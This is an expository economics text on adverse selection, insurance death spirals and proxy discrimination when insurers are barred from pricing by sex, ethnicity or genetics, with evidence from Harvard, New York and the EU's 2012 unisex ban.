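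Economists sometimes use "unravelling" for the missing equilibrium in the Rothschild-Stiglitz model as well as for Akerlof's market collapse. Hendren (2014), in *Unraveling versus Unraveling*, proves that the two cannot both occur. In Akerlof's case, low risks are unwilling to subsidise high risks on any terms, and the market settles at no trade. In the Rothschild-Stiglitz case they are willing, which lets one insurer upset another's contracts.

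In his 2013 paper, Hendren also looked for real markets that meet the no-trade condition, and found them among people whom insurers turn away. Between 2007 and 2009, the four largest American insurers rejected one in seven applications for individually bought health insurance. Hendren asked why they didn't quote a higher price instead. He studied long-term care, disability and life insurance, using a survey in which older Americans estimated how likely they were to suffer the insured event and which later recorded whether it happened. He used insurers' underwriting guidelines to identify the people they would have rejected.

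The answers of people whom insurers would reject helped predict what happened to them, even after accounting for what insurers could observe. Someone who has had a stroke, for instance, may know whether her children will look after her, which an insurer can't easily check. For a market to exist, these people would have had to accept an implicit tax on premiums of 82% in long-term care, 66% in disability and 42% in life insurance. For people whom insurers would accept, the estimates were smaller and not statistically different from zero.

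These estimates depend on a model of how survey answers relate to beliefs, but they fit the pattern of rejections well. Insurers were using visible health conditions to keep out groups with a lot of hidden risk. A ban on using those conditions, combined with a duty to accept all applicants, would put these groups in the same pool as everyone else.

### Harvard's most generous health plan

The clearest documented death spiral took place among the health plans Harvard University offered its staff, which Cutler and Reber (1998) studied in *Paying for Health Insurance*. Harvard offered a generous plan with a wide choice of doctors and several cheaper, more restrictive health maintenance organizations (HMOs). Each plan had to accept any employee at the same price. Until 1995 Harvard paid most of the extra premium for the generous plan. It then switched to paying the same amount towards every plan.

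For a typical mid-salary employee with single cover, the generous plan cost $361 a year more than an average HMO in 1994, $731 more in 1995 and $1,414 more in 1996. About 3,000 of the 10,000 full-time employees belonged to unions that accepted the change a year later, so Cutler and Reber could use them as a comparison group. Among single employees who faced the new prices in 1995, the generous plan's share fell from 18% to 14% that year. In the later group, it fell only from 13% to 12% in 1995, then to 5% in 1996, when those employees faced the new prices.

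The people who left the plan were cheaper to insure than those who stayed. Those who left in the first year were 46 years old on average, while those who stayed were 50. In the second year, average spending was $1,893 for leavers and $2,648 for stayers. The plan's premium rose while HMO premiums fell, and within three years of the reform the plan no longer existed.

Cutler and Reber estimate the resulting loss at 2% to 4% of baseline insurance spending. Harvard saved more than that because insurers competing under the new rules cut their premiums by 5% to 8%, but those savings came out of insurers' profits. Very few employees gave up insurance altogether. One product collapsed because a close substitute was available. Pooled pricing had been in place for years without causing a collapse, until a cut in the subsidy triggered this one.

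### Community rating in New York

In April 1993 New York required health insurers to accept all individuals and small employers and charge them the same price regardless of age, sex or health. Much of what followed looked like a death spiral. Mutual of Omaha raised its rates for single men under 30 by 170%. Enrolment in the two affected markets fell by 2.4% over two years, and the insured population grew older.

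*Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?* (Buchmueller and DiNardo, 2002) compares New York with Pennsylvania, which passed no reform, and Connecticut, where small-group insurers could still vary prices by age and sex. The insured population aged similarly in all three states. New York's enrolment had dropped by 8.6% in the six months before its community rating law took effect.

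Their strictest comparison used national survey data on workers. They took the change in coverage among New York's self-employed and small-firm workers, subtracted the change among workers in large firms, which the law did not cover, and then subtracted the same difference for the other two states. The estimate for 1987 to 1996 was a fall of 1.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. For 1991 to 1996, the period they preferred because New York had already begun to diverge from Pennsylvania before 1991, the estimate was almost exactly zero. A death spiral would also require young workers to leave in greater numbers than older ones, which did not happen.

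The law may still have had some effect, because the margin of error around the later estimate allows for a change of nearly three points in either direction. Individual buyers made up only about a tenth of privately insured adults in New York, so the result mostly concerns small employers, whose workers don't each decide separately whether to join the pool. New York's Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans were already charging community rates voluntarily, so the law changed less for their customers.

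The kind of insurance people bought did change. Among small New York firms that provided insurance, the share offering an HMO rose from 22% in 1991 to 52% in 1995. After the reform, this share rose about 24 points more than in the other two states, and large firms had no similar increase. HMOs' share of the individual market rose from 8% to 25% in two years. Buchmueller and DiNardo interpret this as the Rothschild-Stiglitz response, with tighter control over care and a narrower choice of doctors instead of a smaller payout. In their view, a spiral would spread through the whole market only if something prevented this shift, such as a law requiring every policy to include expensive benefits.

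Japanese car insurance offers weaker evidence in the same direction. Saito (2006), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in the Automobile Insurance Market Under Rate Regulation*, studied a market where regulators forbade insurers to price some attributes of drivers. Among drivers who looked the same to insurers, those with more cover were not generally riskier. But this comparison holds the forbidden attributes fixed, and as Einav and Finkelstein point out for race, controlling for an attribute that insurers see but may not price can hide the selection caused by the restriction. The finding is therefore evidence against hidden knowledge beyond what insurers could see, but much weaker evidence against selection on the attributes they could not use.

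### Why full collapse is rare

Lawmakers who restrict pricing usually also discourage buyers from leaving the market. The Affordable Care Act fined people who had no health insurance, and Dionne and Rothschild describe this requirement as a way to prevent unravelling. They also cite the economist Martin Feldstein's argument that the fine was too small to work. Congress cut the fine to zero from 2019, and the exchanges where people buy individual policies kept operating without it.

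Subsidies are a likely reason. Most exchange customers pay a set share of their income for a benchmark plan, and the government pays the rest. When the premium rises, their own payment doesn't change, so the increase doesn't push them to leave. A flat subsidy offers less protection but still helps. In the uniform-risk example with wealth of 2, a subsidy of 0.21 per policy would bring half the population back into a market that is otherwise empty. The protection lasts only as long as the subsidy, as happened with Harvard's staff. The larger exchange subsidies that Congress introduced in 2021 expired at the end of 2025, leaving many customers to pay more of the premium themselves.

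Public insurance can also stabilise an insurance pool by removing the people who cost the most to insure. American markets with community rating recovered most in states where Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, expanded most among unhealthy adults.

Inertia slows a collapse and gives a regulator or an employer time to react, but it doesn't remove the reason to leave. In the first year of Harvard's reform, 85% of the generous plan's members stayed although its extra cost had doubled. Some of them no doubt valued the plan that highly, but 39% of the remaining members left the following year.

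The textbook model also assumes that people differ only in risk, so those who most want insurance always cost the most to insure. But cautious people may want insurance more and also cost less to insure, because they drive more carefully or look after their health. If this effect is strong enough, each price rise drives away the costlier customers, so the cycle cannot start. Einav and Finkelstein call this advantageous selection. They cite evidence that careful people were more likely to buy long-term care insurance and less likely to enter a nursing home. They also cite evidence that people with higher cognitive ability bought more private insurance to supplement Medicare and had lower medical costs.

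Hendren disputes the long-term care example. He finds that private knowledge about the risk of needing a nursing home is concentrated among people whom insurers reject, and concludes that these rejections prevent adverse selection. The disagreement matters for predicting a ban's effects. If caution keeps the pool stable, it will continue to do so when insurers lose a signal, but if screening does, a ban could cause adverse selection in a market that looks free of it today.

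## How do firms recover a banned signal from permitted ones?

Insurers usually keep other variables that are correlated with the banned one. The market collapses described so far were based on the assumption that insurers lose the banned signal altogether. When an insurer re-estimates its prices without the banned variable, ordinary statistical methods shift part of that variable's effect onto the permitted ones, even if nobody intends or notices it.

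### Where the effect goes

Suppose the cost of insuring a driver depends on a permitted variable X, such as engine power, and a banned variable G, which is 1 for men and 0 for women:

cost = a + bX + cG + e

Here b is the extra cost of one more unit of engine power among drivers of the same sex, and c is the extra cost of a man compared with a woman who has the same engine. The last term, e, covers everything else and is unrelated to X and G. If men tend to drive more powerful cars, X helps predict G. The best straight-line prediction is

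G = g + dX + u

where d is the covariance of X and G divided by the variance of X, and u is the part of G that X can't predict. Substituting this into the first equation gives

cost = (a + cg) + (b + cd)X + (cu + e)

The last bracket is uncorrelated with X, so an insurer that estimates cost from X alone will find a coefficient of b + cd, instead of the b it would find if it included sex. Statisticians call the extra term, cd, omitted-variable bias, but it helps an insurer predict cost when sex is left out. A powerful engine is then also useful as evidence that the driver is a man, and the insurer makes the best use of that evidence with a coefficient of b + cd.

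The earlier example of drivers with small and large cars is a special case in which b is zero, because car size had no effect of its own. High-risk drivers cost $400 more than low-risk ones, and they made up 57% of large-car owners but only 8% of small-car owners, so d is about 0.495. Multiplying $400 by d gives $198, the price difference between large and small cars.

The extra term can also be negative. If men cost more to insure but drove less powerful cars, dropping sex would push the price of engine power below b, and the insurer would understate the risk of powerful engines.

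The shift happens only when the insurer re-estimates its model. If it keeps its old price list and charges everyone an average of the male and female prices, the coefficient on engine power stays at b. The proxy effect would then appear at the next update, so a ban may narrow price differences less after a few years than it does at first.

The European Commission's guidelines on unisex pricing allow factors correlated with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". Engine power meets that condition if b is above zero. But *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) points out that the guidelines give no method for separating b from cd.

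### Keeping the variable and removing the proxy

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to separate them:

1. Estimate the model with the banned variable included, so that the coefficient on X is b.
2. Keep the coefficients on the permitted variables.
3. Give everybody the same value of the banned variable, namely its average.

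The resulting price is

price = a + bX + c × (average of G)

Men and women with the same engine now pay the same, and the charge for engine power reflects only its own effect. Aseervatham and colleagues add that an insurer must weight the average by its actual mix of customers, or its premium income may not match its claims.

The method predicts less accurately than dropping only the banned variable, because it is designed to discard what X reveals about G. It is still more accurate than banning X as well, which would also discard b.

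In a competitive market, an insurer with less accurate prices can lose customers to its rivals. In the car-size example, the method leads back to a single price of $300, because car size has no effect of its own. A rival that only dropped the banned variable could offer small-car owners $231 and take them all. An insurer therefore has as little reason to adopt the method alone as to give up a signal alone, and Aseervatham and colleagues expect insurers just to drop sex as a variable unless the law requires more. If the law required the method, the market in this example would also return to plain pooling, which would give low-risk drivers with small cars more reason to leave.

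The second drawback is that somebody has to collect the banned variable. The insurer can quote a price without knowing a customer's sex, but it needs data on sex to estimate b. Collecting such data is awkward for sex and harder for ethnicity, which many insurers never record. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) tries to address this problem by using data that hold the sensitive attribute only in a privacy-protected form.

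### The discrimination-free price

Pope and Sydnor's steps suit a model with one coefficient for each variable. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, gave a version that works for any model, including a neural network. They compare two prices that an insurer could charge a customer with characteristics X. What they call the unawareness price results from ignoring the banned variable:

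sum over groups of (expected cost given X and the group) × (the group's share among people with that X)

The discrimination-free price changes only the weights:

sum over groups of (expected cost given X and the group) × (a fixed weight for the group)

The weights in the first formula depend on X, which is how X becomes a proxy, while those in the second are the same for everyone. To calculate the second price, an insurer runs its model once for each value of the banned variable and averages the results using those fixed weights. Lindholm and colleagues describe Pope and Sydnor's procedure as essentially the same as theirs, and in a simple additive model the two procedures give the same price if the weights are the groups' shares of all customers.

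Their example is an invented health insurance portfolio in which women claim more often than men and are also more likely to smoke. Women make up 85% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers. The table shows the prices if each claim costs $1,000.

| | Smokers pay | Non-smokers pay | Average woman pays | Average man pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex used | $241 (women), $167 (men) | $214 (women), $159 (men) | $227 | $160 |
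| Sex dropped | $229 | $176 | $203 | $180 |
| Discrimination-free | $200 | $184 | $192 | $185 |

When the insurer stops using sex to set prices, smokers pay $53 more than non-smokers. Smoking itself accounts for $16 of this difference, and the insurer charges the other $37 because a smoker is probably a woman.

The discrimination-free prices bring in slightly too little, $110,770 against claims of $112,000. The insurer can correct this by raising the weight on women from 44.8%, their share of the portfolio, to 48.3%. The prices are also hard to calculate when a permitted variable determines the banned one. If the insurer prices by education and some customers attended a girls' college, it has no data on the cost of men with that education. It then has to drop the variable, or assume that the cost difference between men and women is the same as in other education groups.

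Women still pay $7 more than men on average under the discrimination-free price, because more of them smoke. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) treats this kind of demographic disparity as a separate problem from proxy discrimination. A rule that made both sexes pay the same on average would have to charge female smokers less than male smokers or stop charging smokers more.

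### German car insurance before the ban

Aseervatham and colleagues estimated how much proxies would matter in a real market, using about 37,000 single-driver car liability policies that one German insurer had in force in 2011. The EU ban had not yet taken effect, so their unisex prices are simulated and don't show what insurers later charged.

The researchers first tried to predict claims, but one year of accidents was too little data to recover the insurer's pricing model. They analysed premiums instead, assuming the insurer had based them on sound claims data. They estimated how premiums depended on sex, age, engine power, mileage and the insurer's other variables, then recalculated them once by dropping sex, as they expected the industry to do, and once by following Pope and Sydnor.

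Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than comparable women. Men and women aged 26 to 65 paid roughly the same. Among older drivers, women paid more, with those aged 71 to 75 paying €37 more than comparable men.

Dropping sex from the model reduced the share of premium variation it explained from 74.8% to 74.2%. Aseervatham and colleagues read this as a sign that other variables easily capture part of the effect of sex. But the drop would also be small if sex had hardly mattered for most drivers, and young drivers were a small part of the portfolio.

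The comparison with Pope and Sydnor's prices is better evidence because it isolates the proxy effect. The two sets of unisex prices were almost identical for middle-aged drivers, so proxies had a negligible effect on that group. The prices differed for young and old drivers, and most of all for young women, who would keep part of their discount if the insurer only removed sex from its pricing. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, women's cars averaged 59 kilowatts of engine power and men's averaged 78. The correlation between sex and engine power in this age group was 0.31, the strongest the study found between sex and a pricing variable.

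A simulation tested the effect of stronger correlations in a market with one banned variable and a permitted variable correlated with it. If the insurer only dropped the banned variable instead of using Pope and Sydnor's method, the share of the price gap removed by that method that would return rose from zero with no correlation to about 30% with a correlation of 0.6.

Omitted-variable algebra gives a rule of thumb close to this result. Dropping G from a linear model replaces it with a prediction of G based on the permitted variables. The share of the gap that returns equals the share of the variation in G that those variables explain. With a single permitted variable, this is the square of its correlation with G, or 36% for a correlation of 0.6. Engine power has a correlation of 0.31 with G, so it alone would restore just under 10% of the gap between young men and women, or about €12 of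 €129.

### Why flexible models recover more

Several weak proxies can together restore much more of the gap than one. A variable with a correlation of 0.2 with sex restores only 4% of the gap by itself, but ten such variables, if uncorrelated with each other, would restore 40%. Real variables are correlated with each other, so each new one usually adds less. Still, an insurer with hundreds of variables can predict sex much better than one that knows only engine power. A driver's occupation, which UK motor insurers use, is an obvious addition.

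Firms can also recover some of the signal from interactions between permitted variables. In the German data, young men paid more than young women, but middle-aged men didn't pay more than middle-aged women. A price per kilowatt that varies with the driver's age can reproduce this pattern, whereas a single price would charge men of every age more for their more powerful cars. When Aseervatham and colleagues let the effects of engine power, mileage, the car's age and the length of ownership vary with the driver's age, the model without sex explained 75.0% of premium variation, slightly more than the simpler model had explained with sex included. Some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with sex, but it shows how easily an insurer can make up the lost accuracy.

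Machine-learning models look for such combinations automatically. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that this makes unintentional proxy discrimination almost inevitable. They define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly for that reason. In their example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to BRCA testing. BRCA variants greatly raise the risk of certain cancers, and membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have these cancers in the family. Membership is a proxy for genetic risk, because it would probably stop predicting claims if the model included that risk directly. It probably isn't a proxy for race,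 even though the higher charge falls mostly on Black customers, because adding race to the model wouldn't make membership less predictive.

Prince and Schwarcz argue that removing the obvious proxies doesn't solve the problem because the model will use less obvious ones. This follows from the algebra as long as the remaining variables are correlated with the banned one. But the size of the effect also depends on c, which reflects how much the banned variable adds to predictions made from the permitted ones, and better data can reduce c. If an insurer records how people actually drive, sex may add little to its predictions, leaving little for a proxy to recover. Prince and Schwarcz allow for this by limiting their claim to traits whose predictive power permitted data can't capture more directly. Their argument is legal and includes no measurements, so it can't show how large proxy effects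 are in practice.

### Tests on real prices

Measuring them requires data on the banned variable, which insurers rarely have. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, obtained a car insurance portfolio from around 2000 whose insurer had recorded ethnicity but not used it for pricing. The portfolio covered about 165,000 policy-years and five ethnic groups, identified only by number. Group 1 made 36 claims per 100 policy-years, and the other groups each made between 23 and 26.

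A neural network was trained to predict claims without using ethnicity. The best proxy-free price could reproduce all but 0.28% of the variation in the network's prices. Most of the price difference between ethnic groups remained under discrimination-free prices, so it came from ordinary rating factors that differ between the groups, not from proxies.

Proxy discrimination was small in total but concentrated, and it was strongest for drivers in group 1 aged around 20. For some customers, the predicted number of claims was up to 0.06 a year above the nearest proxy-free figure, in a portfolio that averaged 0.25. One rating variable, which the study disguises for commercial reasons, had a category that contained 17% of group 1 and less than 2% of every other group. By the study's figures, about two-thirds of the customers in that category belonged to group 1, which made up 9% of the portfolio.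 The results also suggest that variables had much of their effect in combination, as one would expect from a neural network.

In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) looked for proxies from outside the firm, using prices that 34 car insurers quoted across Illinois in 2017. They estimated how strongly each insurer's prices followed average insurance losses in a zip code. They then added an indicator for zip codes where most residents were not white and measured how much that estimate changed. By the omitted-variable formula, the change equals cd.

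The coefficient moved by a statistically significant amount for all 34 insurers, and by more than 10% for 16 of them. The largest shift was 22%. The usual test would have found no significant change at any insurer, because it treats the two regressions as if they came from separate samples. Both use the same quotes, so much of the error cancels out when one coefficient is subtracted from the other. Accounting for this made the standard errors 92% smaller on average.

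This is weaker evidence of proxy discrimination than it appears. All the quotes were for a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, and the analysis compared neighbourhoods rather than individuals. It controlled only for average losses and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. Huang and Hooker acknowledge that an insurer's own claims experience in an area could explain some of the shift. They also chose the 10% threshold themselves.

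### Signals that are hard to replace

A proxy can recover only the part of a signal that is correlated with it, and for some signals this part is tiny. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that a model could replace genetic test results with data on television viewing, spending and location, but genetics gives reason to doubt that this would work well. Davey Smith, Lawlor and colleagues (2007) explain in *Clustered Environments and Randomized Genes* that genetic variants, unlike most risk factors for disease, should be unrelated to people's lifestyle and social position, because parents pass on their variants at random. According to *MR-Clust*, a paper on a research method that relies on this fact, a variant is typically distributed independently of traits it doesn't directly influence if people choose partners without regard to the variant.

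A rare signal is even harder to replace. Suppose 250 people in a population of 100,000 carry a dangerous variant, and 20 of them belong to a 100-member online group about the disease. Membership is a strong indicator, since 20% of members are carriers, compared with 0.25% of the population. But an insurer that priced by membership would overcharge the 80 members who don't have the variant and miss the 230 carriers outside the group. By the rule of thumb above, it would restore less than 2% of the price gap between carriers and everyone else.

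There are exceptions. Family history can be a good proxy for an inherited variant, and so can a medical measurement that the variant affects, such as cholesterol. Some variants are more common in particular ethnic groups, so ancestry may help predict them. People may also change what they read, buy or search for after a test result or a relative's diagnosis. A model trained on data on this behavior would mainly find carriers who know or suspect they are at risk, who are also the ones likely to cause adverse selection.

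## What happened in Europe after sex was banned from insurance pricing in 2012?

From 21 December 2012, no insurer in the European Union could use sex to set prices, though its other variables could partly replace that information. A 2004 EU directive already required equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services, but it let member states exempt insurance where sex was a determining factor in assessing risk. The European Court of Justice struck down that exemption in *Case C-236/09* (2011), known as Test-Achats after the Belgian consumer association that brought it. The court objected that the exemption had no time limit, so insurers might keep charging men and women differently indefinitely, contrary to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It ruled on 1 March 2011 and gave insurers 21 months to adapt.

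The ban applies only to new contracts. According to the European Commission's *EU rules on gender-neutral pricing in insurance* (2012), some insurers let customers sign before the deadline for policies that started up to 90 days later. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) allowed insurers to use true risk factors correlated with sex. But the law firm Pinsent Masons warned that charging builders more because they crash more often could amount to indirect discrimination, since most builders are men, and that using shoe size as a stand-in for sex would be unlawful.

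The Society of Actuaries (2012) counted nine member states that already required unisex pricing for some products before the ban, most often for car insurance. All 27 had exempted life insurance and annuities.

### What forecasters expected

The most detailed forecast for the United Kingdom was *The Use of Gender in Insurance Pricing* (2010), which the economics consultancy Oxera produced for the Association of British Insurers, whose members wanted to keep the exemption. Actuaries took the claims models of several large car insurers, removed sex as a factor and recalculated the expected cost of each policy. Individual insurers supplied similar calculations for their own customers. The life insurance figures are only an illustration based on typical premiums.

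| Product and customers | Women's premiums | Men's premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Car, under 25, several insurers | up almost 25% | down 10% |
| Car, aged 17, one insurer | up 15% | down 15% |
| Car, aged 75, one insurer | down about 10% | up about 4% |
| Private medical, aged 35 to 50, one insurer | down by up to 12% | up by up to 15% |
| Private medical, over 60, one insurer | up by up to 8% | down 7% |
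| Term life, illustration | up 14% to 20% | down 0% to 5% |

The two forecasts for young drivers differ partly because of proxies. In the model covering several insurers, the remaining variables could capture little of the effect of sex. The single insurer let them capture as much as they could, so its 17-year-old women kept some of their discount through lower premiums for the cars and jobs that young women tend to have. At one large insurer, women made up about 70% of Mini drivers but 30% of BMW drivers. The customers in the two forecasts also differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 25% and 15% to proxies.

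Experience in the United States suggested that increases of this size were realistic. Montana banned pricing by sex and marital status in 1985. A survey of 12 insurers there found that after the ban, single 23-year-old women paid 18% to 20% more, while single men of the same age paid 27% to 28% less. In Michigan, single women under 25 paid up to 21% more after a similar change.

The life insurance illustration shows how one sex can lose without the other gaining much. Suppose women pay £25 a year, men pay £30, and 70% of customers are men. The break-even unisex premium is £28.50. An insurer that charges this loses money if men make up more than 70% of its next customers, so it may add a margin for that risk and charge everyone £30. Women then pay 20% more and men save nothing. Oxera expected such margins mainly during the transition, while insurers were unsure how their rivals would set prices.

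Men would lose on annuities. Before the ban, a 65-year-old man with £100,000 could buy an income of £6,510 a year, while a woman of the same age could buy £6,111 because she could expect to collect it for almost three years longer. Since men bought most annuities, Oxera expected the majority of buyers to lose at least 2% of their pension income.

Oxera did not expect any of these markets to unravel, because drivers had to have insurance and most people with a private pension at the time had to turn part of it into an annuity. This prediction deserves some weight because it did not help Oxera's client argue against a ban.

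### Car insurance in the United Kingdom

The first figures after the ban suggested that the forecasts were far too high. *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?* (Gil-Bazo, 2016) cites an analysis by the price comparison site GoCompare of 7 million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013. Premiums fell by £146 overall and by £59 for women. Only women aged 17 to 20 saw a rise, of £9.

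The £9 rise does not show that the forecasts were wrong, because they assumed that nothing else would change. UK car premiums had been falling even before the deadline, partly because of stronger competition, according to the European Commission. Suppose a young woman's quote was £1,500 in November 2012 and the market then fell by 15%. Without the ban, she would have paid £1,275 a year later. If she paid £1,509, the ban raised her premium by 18%, well within the forecast range, although her quote barely changed. A proper test would compare her premiums with those of a young man who drove the same car, which is impossible with only an average for each sex.

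The same data do suggest that men's and women's prices converged in the first year. If £146 is the average fall for both sexes together, men's quotes must have fallen by more, so the gap between men's and women's quotes shrank by at least £87. This assumes the mix of people asking for quotes stayed roughly the same.

The gap later widened again. The usual figures come from another comparison site, Confused.com, which estimated the average gap immediately after the ban at £27, according to Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination*. In January 2017, The Guardian's *How an EU gender equality ruling widened inequality* reported "a four-fold rise in premiums" for men. Because men's premiums had not quadrupled, the claim makes sense only as a statement about the gap, which would have grown to roughly £100.

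If insurers obeyed the law, a man and a woman with the same details got the same quote, so this gap came from differences in their cars, jobs, mileage and driving records, and from how much insurers charged for each. A wider gap could mean that insurers were charging more for variables correlated with sex, as they would after re-estimating their models without it. It could also mean that the men asking for quotes had changed, or that all premiums had risen and the gap had grown with them.

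The date of the £27 figure affects how much proxies could explain. Proxies can at most restore the original gap, so if men were paying £27 more before the ban, proxies alone could not have produced a £100 gap after it. GoCompare's figures make the later date more plausible, since a £27 gap could not have shrunk by £87 unless women ended up paying more than men. The two sites have different customers, though, so this comparison is rough.

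*Sheilas wheels within Sheilas wheels*, a commentary on the episode, offers a different explanation for why the gap grew, though it concedes that nobody really knows. In its account, once insurers could no longer use sex as a shortcut, they gave more weight to mileage, claims, convictions and occupation, and discovered that women were much safer than their old discount had implied. This explanation has a weakness, because an insurer can work out what its female customers cost on average by adding up their claims, without any data on mileage or convictions. If women had been paying too much for their risk before 2012, a rival could have won them by charging less.

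### Did insurers use occupation as a proxy?

Occupation was the obvious stand-in for sex. One large insurer told Oxera that, among its rating factors, only age was more strongly correlated with sex. Some insurers interviewed before the ban worried that regulators might restrict occupation too, because it looked more like a stand-in for sex than choice of car did.

After the ban, the AA's index of UK premiums suggested that insurers were giving more weight to occupation. The credit-rating agency Fitch disputed that this made occupation a proxy for sex. In Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*, Fitch argued that insurers can learn about a person's driving habits and lifestyle from their job, and that they had used occupation for years. Fitch also cited a 2011 Confused.com survey, taken before the ruling, in which occupation did not appear to be a proxy for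 sex.

That survey cannot settle the question, because insurers could price by sex directly before the ruling and had no need of a proxy. Occupation, like engine power, can also be both a risk factor in its own right and a proxy for sex. If the price for an occupation such as nursing changed when insurers removed sex from the model, that would reveal a proxy effect, because the risk from the job itself would not have changed.

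Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, studied UK car insurance quotes by occupation and reported proxy pricing among young drivers. The earlier simulations on German data pointed to the same age group. Quotes don't show how many drivers work in those occupations, so McDonald's finding is better evidence that proxy pricing happened than of how much it changed the average gap.

Some insurers measured driving directly instead. A new company, Drive Like a Girl, insured both sexes but required every customer to fit a device that recorded their driving. In 2010 Oxera had expected cost and privacy worries to keep such devices from spreading soon, but the ban gave insurers another reason to try them. Careful young women can regain their discount this way, and careful young men, whom the old system charged as average men, can get one too. The company's name may also have attracted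 more women. Oxera had predicted that insurers would use marketing to influence their mix of customers once they could no longer set prices by sex.

### German health insurance

UK drivers could not leave the market without giving up driving, but some Germans could leave private health insurance, or never join it, and still be well insured. Most Germans have social health insurance, with premiums that depend on income and never depended on sex. About 10% have private insurance, with premiums that depend on individual risk and used to be higher for women. High earners, the self-employed, civil servants and people in mini-jobs (small part-time jobs) may choose between the two, although returning from private to social insurance is difficult.

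The ban should therefore have made private insurance more attractive to women and less attractive to men. Huang and Salm (2019) tested this in *The effect of a ban on gender-based pricing on risk selection*, using a yearly household survey. Their sample covered 25,758 people between 2004 and 2014, of whom 820 switched from social to private insurance. The ban affected both sexes, so neither could serve as a comparison group for the other. Huang and Salm instead measured how the difference between men's and women's switching rates changed after 2012.

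Before the ruling, women were 0.7 percentage points less likely than comparable men to switch to private insurance in a given year. The ban raised women's rate by 0.4 points relative to men's, closing more than half of the gap. The effect was largest among people who could respond most freely to prices. It was 3.7 points among the self-employed, whose original gap was 3.2 points, and 2.2 points among mini-jobbers, whose original gap was 1.9 points. Among employees, it was 0.3 points.

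Huang and Salm found no significant effect among civil servants, which they attribute to the large subsidies that civil servants receive only if they insure privately. That explanation is plausible, but there were only 630 observations of civil servants, too few to detect an effect of the size found elsewhere.

Women's switching to private insurance increased relative to men's because men's rate of joining fell sharply after the ban, while women's stayed flat or declined slightly. Women's private premiums fell by 5.8% relative to men's, mostly because men's premiums rose. Women paid about as much as before the ruling, or more.

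The premium estimate probably understates the change for new customers, because the survey covered everyone with private insurance, including people who had signed before the deadline and kept their old contracts. Women had been paying about 17% more than comparable men, and the fall in their premiums relative to men's closed only about a third of that gap. A fall of a few percent across all policyholders could reflect a much larger change in the price of new policies.

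Women use more health care than men. Among the privately insured, women reported an average of 2.5 doctor visits and men 1.5. Huang and Salm infer that the ban made the private pool costlier and the social pool cheaper, because fewer healthy, high-earning men were leaving the social system. This is adverse selection, but the men who stayed out of private insurance remained in another pool, unlike the low-risk people in Akerlof's model, and their income-based premiums helped pay for everyone else in it.

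They could not observe this change in the pools directly because the survey had no data on health spending. They found no significant effect on the number of doctor visits. The survey also lacked private premiums for 2013 and details of what each policy covered, so some of the apparent change in price may reflect people choosing different policies.

The gaps between men and women were already changing before the court ruled, which is another reason for caution. In 2010 women's switching rate relative to men's was 0.5 points higher than in earlier years. That is slightly more than the effect later attributed to the ban, although the estimate is much less precise. Women's premiums relative to men's were about 8% higher in 2010 than in earlier years, a significant change and larger than the fall after 2012. A separate test of switching in each year found no significant change before the ban,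 which supports the result on switching and makes it more secure than the result on premiums.

The mix of customers also changed slowly. A change of 0.4 percentage points means that, relative to men, four more women per 1,000 eligible joined private insurance each year. At this rate, insurers have years to adjust their prices, and existing customers don't all leave at once because it is difficult to return to social insurance.

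### German annuities

If the ban changed what people bought in health insurance, it should also have changed what they bought in annuities, where women again cost insurers more. *On the Demand Effects of Rate Regulation* (Jaspersen, Richter and Soika, 2015) had a better comparison group than most studies of the ban. It used data on 18,764 German contracts that one large European insurer sold between 2011 and 2014. Some were Riester contracts, a state-subsidised form of pension saving. German law had required insurers to price these without regard to sex since 2006, so the ban changed only the prices of the other contracts.

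All the contracts were variable annuities. The customer pays in for many years, often more than 30, the insurer invests the money in a mix of stocks and bonds, and the fund then pays an income for life. Customers chose between two kinds of protection when they signed:

- **A minimum income.** Every contract guaranteed one, but customers chose how much of their money went into stocks: 30%, 50% or 70%. The guarantee is worth more with more stocks, because the fund is then more likely to fall short. It also costs more to provide for women, who collect the income for longer.
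- **A guarantee period.** Customers could have payments continue to their heirs for up to 30 years if they died early. This costs more to provide for men, who die younger.

Unisex pricing made the first kind of protection cheaper for women and more expensive for men, and had the opposite effect on the second. Women should therefore have chosen more stocks and shorter guarantee periods, and men the reverse.

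After the ban, both men and women put just over three percentage points less into stocks and chose guarantee periods about ten months shorter, compared with buyers of Riester contracts. The drop in stock investment was about four times the usual difference between men and women in the same data. Women bought less of the protection that had become cheaper for them, and men also bought less of it.

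The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The average guarantee period rose slightly in the affected contracts and about six times as much in Riester contracts. The estimated reduction therefore assumes that, without the ban, buyers of the affected contracts would have changed their choices as Riester buyers did. When Jaspersen and colleagues used only the newest version of the contracts, the effect on stocks dropped to just under two points and both effects were borderline statistically significant.

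Jaspersen and colleagues suggest that customers may have bought less protection because they believed bad publicity about the ban, whatever actually happened to prices. Before the ban, the German insurers' association warned that both sexes would pay more on average. After it took effect, the tabloid *Bild* ran the headline "Unisex Tariffs: Why now EVERYBODY pays more". Schanze's *Injustice by Generalization* mentions a similar headline in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* of 11 January 2013. Jaspersen and colleagues had no data to test the publicity explanation, which they call speculation. If it is right, the effect should have faded as press coverage declined.

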